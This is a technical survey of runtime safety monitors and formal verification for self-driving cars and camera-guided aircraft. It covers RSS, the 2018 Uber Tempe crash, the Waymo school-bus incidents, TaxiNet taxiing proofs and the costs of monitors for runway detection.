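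In a broader test, REDriver succeeded on 7 of 14 legal clauses, meaning that the car obeyed each of them in more than half of the runs. The other seven failed because of limitations in the simulator, such as a car with no working fog lights. Sun and colleagues prove that each correction raises a smoothed version of the score, but the corrected plan may still be illegal. REDriver also treats Apollo's planner as a black box and has no physical model of the car, so it may move a planned position without checking that the speeds still fit. RSS and online verification have stronger guarantees because they cover only collisions and use an explicit model of how vehicles move.

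### RSS beside a learned driver

RSS limits a car's commands no matter how the software arrived at them, so it can act as a safety check on a learned planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat everyday driving as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results, and reserve the RSS limits for extreme cases, which should be rare in a comfortable ride.

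The formula, proof and premises of RSS are public, and researchers outside Mobileye have checked the rules for driving along a lane. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of fully automated vehicles.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* goes further, saying that a car with RSS will never initiate a dangerous situation and so "will never cause an accident". That follows from the proof only where the premises hold, and Koopman and colleagues show how easily ice or worn brakes can break them. The company also believes that such cars would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth of the rate of cars with human drivers. The 2017 paper uses the same factor as a target, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand a reduction from one death in a million hours of driving to one in a billion. Mobileye's figure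 is a forecast that cars will reach that target, not a measurement. Being "responsible for" fewer accidents is also a weaker claim than being in fewer accidents, since a collision with a pedestrian who crosses on red would not count.

A car with several rule-based layers also needs an order of priority among them. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing another collision, even if this breaks the rules about lane markings. A traffic-law monitor that checked only the markings would steer it back towards the object. Engineers can prevent this conflict by ranking the collision rule above the lane-marking rules in advance.

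Every monitor described here takes its distances and speeds from the car's perception, which usually relies on machine learning, so it cannot check in the same way whether the car has noticed an object at all. If perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check against the RSS rule.

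## The 2018 Uber crash and monitors that depend on learned perception

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds. The vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was 107 metres away and needed only about 39 metres to stop.

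### How the software lost track of her

The SUV was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, and the woman was crossing from the left. Uber's software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be to continue along that lane.

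Two design decisions made this prediction fail. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the pedestrian's measured speed to predict that she would cross there, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

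| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
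| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

A separate monitor that applied a safe-distance rule like that of RSS to this data would have raised no alarm while the SUV still had room to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software could command, needs the 39 metres mentioned above. The SUV was that far from the point of impact about two seconds before the crash. At that moment, the software's data described a bicycle travelling along the next lane in the same direction as the SUV, and a car doesn't have to brake for a cyclist who is keeping to another lane. The monitor would have raised no alarm at the earlier steps either, since a stationary object in another lane is no reason to brake.

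The data first showed the pedestrian in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 28 metres away. A distance rule would have triggered braking then. It would have been too late to stop, but with the same half-second delay, the SUV would have hit her at about 25 mph rather than 39. Uber's software instead planned to steer around her on the right, which would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right.

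The monitor could have followed its rule correctly and still failed to save the pedestrian, because it would have applied the rule to wrong information about the road. The proof behind RSS assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of other road users, and in this crash that assumption was false.

The sensors worked. Lidar had been measuring the pedestrian's position for more than five seconds before the crash, and comparing successive positions would probably have shown an object moving across the road towards the SUV's lane, even without identifying it. The software lost this information when it reclassified her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a reclassification and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian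 at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging for this crash, but engineers had already studied the crash in detail when they changed the software.

### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for the next second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres.

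If the hazard remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Immediate braking would have slowed the SUV before impact, but by how much depends on Uber's braking limits. The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from then on would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength and the SUV would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed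 the delay, quadrupled the build-up limit, and let the software brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

Even a monitor with perfect information needs a fallback that acts on its alarm. Uber had made a person the main fallback, and a better distance rule could not have fixed that.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving that evening. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the SUV slowly could see a colleague dressed similarly to the pedestrian from 194 metres away.

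The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. In the year before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, so it had reason to doubt that a lone operator would be a reliable fallback.

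Volvo had also equipped the SUV with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system switched on. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 of the variations the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's intended range for protecting pedestrians. Even if the system would have prevented the collision in far fewer than 17 of 20 cases, it would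 have been better than having no backup. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which braking command takes priority, which shows that the two systems could have worked together all along.

### Guards with and without learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby use the Tempe crash to explain why perception is the hardest part of a self-driving car to assure. They consider Uber's method of combining sensor data particularly poor and note that better methods now exist, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

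They describe an autonomous system as working from two models. The local model lists what is currently around the vehicle, such as the road layout and other road users. The domain model describes how such things behave, including the physics of braking. People can write down the domain model and check it, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did for following distances. The local model comes from perception, which usually relies on machine learning for a car in traffic.

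Bloomfield and Rushby therefore divide guarded systems into two classes. In an "assuredly guarded" system, such as the geofenced drone, the guard uses no machine learning for either perception or action, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard relies on machine learning, usually for perception. A self-driving car that checks its plans with RSS is in this class if it gets its distances from a neural network. Even if the RSS arithmetic is proved correct, the guard as a whole isn't assured.

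Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a simple collision detector with emergency braking would be enough to move a car into the assured class, because forward collisions are only one kind of accident. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association, which found current emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at junctions. Some emergency braking systems also use learned perception, so they don't automatically count as conventional.

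They also give the opposing view that a small set of simple guards might be enough, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, however the accident began. Engineers would have to show that the guards always choose the right response. This view seems more plausible for a slow shuttle than for a car on a motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

### Ways to arrange the guards

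Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures. The simplest has no guard, and the others differ mainly in the source of the guard's information about the road.

The simplest guard to build shares the main system's perception. In the form Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, RSS and REDriver, the monitor for Chinese traffic laws, both work this way. Such a guard can catch a reckless plan but not an error in perception. In Tempe, it would have received the same perception output, which placed the bicycle in the wrong lane.

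Engineers can instead give the guard its own perception, with different sensors or differently trained software. The guard's task may then be easier, because it could detect objects without classifying them and keep a generous margin around each, whereas the main system has to tell pedestrians from cyclists to predict what they will do. Such a guard would have had no labels to change in Tempe. However, it would probably raise more false alarms, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that even this simpler perception is hard to assure credibly. They consider two separate pictures of the road no better than a shared one unless the system compares them.

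They prefer to combine several different perception systems into a single local model, which they call weakly assured. This has to be done carefully, since the way systems were combined was part of the problem in Tempe. One method they favour uses the existing model of the road to predict what the sensors should detect next. If a vehicle that has been visible for some time suddenly disappears, this counts as a large prediction error. The software can then allow for the possibility that something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds, has moved in front of the vehicle, and the car can change lanes as a precaution. Uber's software did nearly the opposite, discarding an object's history whenever it gave the object a new label.

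None of these arrangements provides strong assurance unless engineers add a conventional emergency backup that uses no machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the learned guard as well, so that the crude backup has to act less often. Suppose a car is approaching a cardboard box that the main system has identified and is prepared to drive over. The backup detects only an obstruction and would brake hard. The learned guard also treats the box as an obstruction, but it detects the box earlier and has time to change lanes. The main system may also have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because the backup would classify it as dangerous.

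The most elaborate architecture has several conventional backups, each designed for a narrow set of driving conditions (the micro-ODDs that Koopman and colleagues proposed for RSS). In dense traffic, the backup could be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it could be a camera system without machine learning that looks farther ahead and slows the car. Another detector recognises the current conditions and selects the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to assure. That may be true of telling a highway from a city street, but recognising an icy bridge would be much harder.

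### Why two systems may fail together

The argument that two perception systems can provide strong assurance without a conventional backup depends on their failures being independent. Suppose a car has a camera system and a lidar system, and each misses a hazard once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the car needs the hazard detected). If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard only once in 100 million demands.

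The probability that both systems fail is P(camera fails) × P(lidar fails, given that the camera has failed). The second factor is one in 10,000 only if the situations in which the camera fails are no harder for lidar than others, and usually they are harder. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, and each system fails in a tenth of the hard situations and in none of the easy ones. Each system then fails once in 10,000 demands overall. Even if their failures are independent within the hard situations, both fail in a hundredth of those, or once in 100,000 demands, which is 1,000 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict.

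Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing can't validate independence at failure rates this low. To claim a joint failure rate of one in 100 million with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million representative demands without a joint failure. Looking only at the cases where the camera fails wouldn't shorten the test. Engineers would need about 30,000 of these cases, with lidar succeeding in every one, and because the camera fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting them would also take about 300 million demands.

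Testing can support a more modest claim. If lidar detects the hazard in all 29 cases where the camera missed it, engineers can say with 95% confidence that lidar fails in at most a tenth of such cases. With one camera failure per 10,000 demands, collecting 29 failures would take about 290,000 demands, and the result would support a joint failure rate of at most one in 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can justify modest confidence that failures are independent and can detect signs that they are not.

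Even this depends on testing with representative demands, which rare situations make difficult. In San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such an event. They add that difficult cases don't seem to run out as engineers collect more.

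Combining diverse perception systems is still worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations are generally more reliable than their individual members, although it is hard to say by how much in a particular car. If a second system catches nine out of ten of the first one's failures, uncaught failures become ten times rarer. That isn't enough to replace a conventional backup, but it could reduce how often the backup brakes hard from every week to every couple of months, which passengers might accept.

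### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

If the main system improves, the backup has fewer situations to handle, but they may be the ones it handles worst. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this could make a car less safe overall in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022).

The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network learned by trial and error to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Five versions of it, called C1 to C5, were saved during training. The safety monitor used no machine learning. It compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and triggered emergency braking if the object was too close. The monitor stayed the same throughout the experiment.

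Each version drove 150 routes at four traffic levels, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. The researchers first recorded every trip without the monitor. They then repeated each trip with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They called the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented its "coverage".

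The number of crashes left over is the network's own crash rate multiplied by the share that the monitor fails to prevent:

crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage).

C2 and C5 were the two safest versions without the monitor. They compare as follows:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
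|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the extra training made the car safer without the monitor but less safe with it. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The monitor could correct many of C2's mistakes, and C5 had learned to avoid a lot of these by itself.

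Averaged over the traffic levels, C2 with the monitor crashed 0.154 times per kilometre, and C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times. A manufacturer that measured coverage once, on C2, and reused the figure for C5 would have calculated a rate of 0.107 for C5 and mistaken the increase for a clear improvement.

Even C5 drove very badly, crashing about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to real cars. The 4% difference in default traffic could easily be chance, although the differences at the other levels are larger and in the same direction. The monitored car was safer with C5 than with C1, so training did help over the whole period. The setup also favoured the monitor, because its false alarms could not cause crashes, whereas sudden braking on a real road can. The experiment shows that the effect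 can happen, but not how often it does.

This result undermines the case for testing the network and the monitor separately and multiplying the results, which would take much less testing than measuring the crash rate of the whole car. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the two together whenever the network changes. The result also limits Winther and Fredriksen's claim that the AI can keep learning in service behind an independent safety function. The claim holds for the geofenced drone, because the proof covers every command that any network could give, but not for a monitor that prevents three crashes in four, because retraining can change which crashes remain.

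### Stopped school buses

Some rules are easy to write but hard to apply. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until the signals are off. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with this rule in at least two cities.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one such case. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo said that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children.

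Waymo says it finished installing a software fix across the fleet in November 2025, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says the defect could make the cars pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. Schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

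The violations continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin had counted 23 and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

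Official findings do not yet show that perception was the main cause. The regulator's new inquiry is meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo's own account of the first case points to perception, but it is not an official finding.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, the most detailed official account of a single case. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody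 crashed. As in Tempe, the system relied on a person at the decisive moment, but here the person responded in time and made the wrong judgement.

A monitor for this rule would need only a line or two of code: if a school bus ahead has active signals, the car must stay stopped. But its input would have to include whether the bus has active signals, which is the same information the car requested from the assistant. A distance rule can't replace this one, because a car can pass a stopped bus while keeping well away from every visible child, and the law exists largely to protect children who have not yet come into view. A radar-based emergency backup can measure the distance to the bus but can't detect whether its lights are flashing.

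School buses could broadcast a radio signal whenever the stop arm is out, much as aircraft transmit their positions. A conventional monitor could then apply the rule without interpreting images. But it would protect children only around buses with working transmitters, and it would have to override a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer.

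## Camera-guided taxiing and landing, where both approaches have been tried

A taxiway is simpler than a city street because it has a painted centerline and a fixed position on the map, and an aircraft that gets into trouble there can usually stop. This has let engineers try both runtime monitoring and verification on the same system, a neural network that guides an aircraft by camera.

### TaxiNet and its two numbers

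Boeing developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates two numbers from each picture taken by a camera on the wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

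One version of the controller uses the formula φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where φ is the steering angle in degrees, p is the cross-track error and θ is the heading error. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the line and points 10 degrees away from it, the controller steers 8.1 degrees back toward the line.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives two safety rules for the whole system. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, which would take it off the taxiway, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Boeing also wanted good steering, and its main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

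On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's estimates were wrong by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. An error on one image does little harm if the next estimate corrects it, but a persistent error doesn't cancel out. If the position estimate were always off by 2 metres in the same direction, the controller would steer until the estimate reached zero, and the aircraft would settle 2 metres to the side of the line.

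### Why nobody can write the rule in pixels

The taxiway rule can be written as one inequality, |p| ≤ 8. A matching requirement for the network might be that its estimate is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres for every picture taken 2 metres left of the centreline. This is harder to write formally because the set of all such pictures is difficult to define. TaxiNet's colour images are 360 by 200 pixels, so each consists of 216,000 numbers, which change with the sun, rain, tyre marks and dirt on the lens.

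Shrinking the images doesn't help much. A grey image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10³⁰⁸ forms, nearly all of which look like static. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that, to state the requirement, engineers would have to separate the images that look like a runway from the rest. (This is Sydney Katz, not the lead author of Reluplex.) The ACAS Xu networks didn't have this problem because their five inputs were physical quantities.

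*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for monitors. A factory robot must not hit anyone. If it has a laser sensor, engineers can turn this requirement into a rule that the robot must stop when the measured distance is less than its braking distance. They cannot write an equivalent rule for a camera, because no single pixel value means "person" or "centreline".

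Researchers often settle for local robustness to small pixel changes. Katz and colleagues object that this covers only noise, not the changes in lighting and skid marks that an aircraft is more likely to encounter.

### Monitors that don't need the network

The runtime approach avoids pixels by checking the aircraft's position some other way. Collins Aerospace led this work with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, in a programme called Assured Autonomy run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) starts from the view that current methods can't verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the design, which has four monitors:

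- The GPS monitor estimates the cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate. The system uses it only if both of the others are unavailable.
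- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Its job is to let the aircraft recover after a temporary intervention.

The order makes sense because of how the errors grow. A sideways error of 0.05 metres per second in the GPS velocity puts the position estimate off by 3 metres after a minute. An inertial sensor error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it off by only half a metre after 10 seconds but by 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover only a short gap.

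The first three monitors use no machine learning, so the system is assuredly guarded in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, as long as the confidence monitor can't overrule the others. Engineers used software to turn formal specifications into the part that selects a monitor and the part that chooses the fallback, with proofs that both parts are correct.

The fallback has two levels, "slow" and "halt". Stopping on a runway is risky because another aircraft may be about to use it, so Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops there as a requirement. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to produce a better estimate. For example, an aircraft that points 10 degrees off the line and brakes at 1 metre per second squared from 5 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways. At half that speed, it drifts only about half a metre, so the monitor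 can wait longer before halting it.

One reason to use a neural network, even if GPS and edge detection can locate the aircraft, is that the controller must be much more accurate than the monitor. A position that may be wrong by 3 metres is not accurate enough for following a line to within 1.5 metres, but a monitor can use it to enforce an 8-metre limit by stopping the aircraft when it seems to be 5 metres off.

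The team tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One learned only from morning images and was tested at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and was tested at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the parts work together, and training data that covers too few lighting conditions is a realistic fault. But a few demonstrations can't establish a failure rate, and Cofer doesn't give one. He also asks whether monitors and fallbacks can always be simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because the line is painted and the map is fixed.

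### Proofs over generated images

Katz and colleagues tried to verify a camera-based controller for the same task. Since nobody can write down the set of plausible images, they trained another network to produce it. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. The proof then works like this:

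1. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. It produces an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels.
2. Engineers connect the generator to the network that reads the image. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for the tools that worked on ACAS Xu.
3. They divide positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering commands that any of the generated images could cause.
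4. From those bounds they work out every cell the aircraft could reach, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for HorizontalCAS.

The runway in the experiment extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn back. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

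This closed-loop proof about a camera-based system holds only for images that the generator can produce, which limits its apparent advance over the ACAS Xu work. A real image will almost never match a generated one exactly, so strictly speaking the theorem may not cover any picture the camera takes. Katz and colleagues address this by measuring the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the nearest generated one. The distances were small for the generator they used.

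One generator the researchers rejected had learned to make only images of the gaps between the centreline's dashes. A proof based on it would have been about a runway without dashes, and nothing in the proof itself would have revealed the mistake. Even with the better generator, they had to narrow the range of the two extra numbers because the images at the extremes had flaws, which also narrowed what they proved.

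The training images all came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Other weather and times of day were left for later work. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verification by sampling, gives an idea of how much conditions matter. Its test started an aircraft 5 metres off the line, pointing 10 degrees away from it, and added random noise to every pixel. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft was less than 90% likely to be within 1 metre of the line. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because the generator was never trained to make noisy images.

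### Replacing the network with a table of its mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of how often TaxiNet makes each mistake, and then analyse the whole system. They therefore don't need to generate images, and the size of the network no longer affects the analysis.

One analysis of TaxiNet sorts positions into five classes and headings into three (straight, left and right), and counts how often TaxiNet gives each answer for each true class. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right. A program called PRISM combines these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability of breaking a safety rule within a given number of steps.

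A two-step example shows the method. An aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. With the published probabilities, TaxiNet's mistakes cause a needless right turn about 27% of the time, leaving the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, a further mistake causes another right turn about 3.7% of the time, which in this coarse model takes the heading past 35 degrees. The chance of both turns is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

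The calculation treats each mistake as independent of the others. But if a tyre mark causes an error in one image, it will probably cause the same error in the next, and a run of identical mistakes is more dangerous than scattered ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues themselves state two other assumptions, that the test images are representative and that the mix of images doesn't change over time.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how much the second assumption matters by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the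 time. It was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images, as in the earlier analysis, gave 31%, which greatly overstates the risk in bright light and greatly understates it in the dark.

Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when the order of conditions is unknown. If the risk in each stretch of taxiing is at most ε in any lighting, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The bound requires a condition on the aircraft's state that holds again at the end of every stretch. It also grows quickly. For example, a risk of 1% per stretch allows up to 63% over 100 stretches. Someone must still identify the conditions in advance, since splitting the data into bright and dark does not account for snow.

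The table can also be used to analyse a network and its monitor together. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a monitor that checks TaxiNet's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on the images that passed, and the calculated risk fell.

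The calculated probability of aborting is very small, but it again assumes that images fail independently. If 18% of images fail and the limit is ten, independent failures would cause an abort about three times in 100 million. Ten images of the same foggy taxiway would all be likely to fail, so real aborts would be far more common.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts with the controller and the aircraft and derives what TaxiNet's outputs must satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe. This gives engineers a requirement for the network that doesn't refer to the pixels in its input images, but they still need evidence that the network meets it, or a monitor that detects when it doesn't.

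### Three kinds of monitor for landing

Landing by camera is harder than taxiing because an aircraft can't stop in the air. The system first finds the runway in the image, then computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies runway detection and uses it to distinguish three kinds of monitor that engineers often confuse.

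The first kind of monitor checks that conditions are within the operational design domain. For landing, these include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with the usual markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the angle of descent and the aircraft's attitude. Conventional sensors can measure most of these conditions, and the monitor is a list of comparisons that engineers can verify.

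The second kind checks for images unlike the training data. The monitor in the experiment measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). If any of these is outside its usual range in training, the monitor rejects the image before the detector uses it.

The third kind of monitor checks for signs that the network is making a mistake. Dario and colleagues call the set of images that a network handles correctly its "model scope". Nobody has proved where this scope ends, and finding its exact limits would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. For correct detections in training, the monitor records the values in the network's last layer before the output, groups them, and draws a box around each group. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

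Images outside the intended domain, images unlike the training data, and images the network gets wrong are not always the same ones. An image of a desert runway can be within the intended domain but still unfamiliar if the training data had no desert runways. A network may also handle unfamiliar images well and fail on ordinary ones.

The training set shows how hard the first category is to pin down. It contained 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio for this task, but only 64% of them were inside the approach cone. Dario and colleagues removed the others before training. The monitor in the experiment checked only the cone, since the images included no information about weather or visibility. It also needs the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which the camera system is meant to find. As with taxiing, this works if a rough position is enough for the monitor.

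### What the alarms cost

The researchers tested a small object detector called YOLOv5-n on 2,212 new synthetic images of 79 runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't overlap the true one closely enough. Without a monitor, 20.2% of the images produced an error. They then measured each monitor with three quantities from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*: the errors it catches ("safety gain"), the errors it misses ("residual hazard") and the correct results it rejects ("availability cost"). The table gives them per 1,000 images:

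| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by rejecting as many images at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Design domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch about half the errors, nearly the sum of what each catches alone. The last column, calculated from their results, makes this look much less impressive. Together, the three monitors reject 408 of 1,000 images and catch 97 of the 202 errors, while rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82. The error rate among the images they accept is still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% among all images.

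Only the model-scope monitor does clearly better than chance. The first monitor, however, is meant to keep the system within its intended conditions, so it should reject an image from outside the cone even if the detector gets it right. But a high rejection rate is a problem whatever the reason, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

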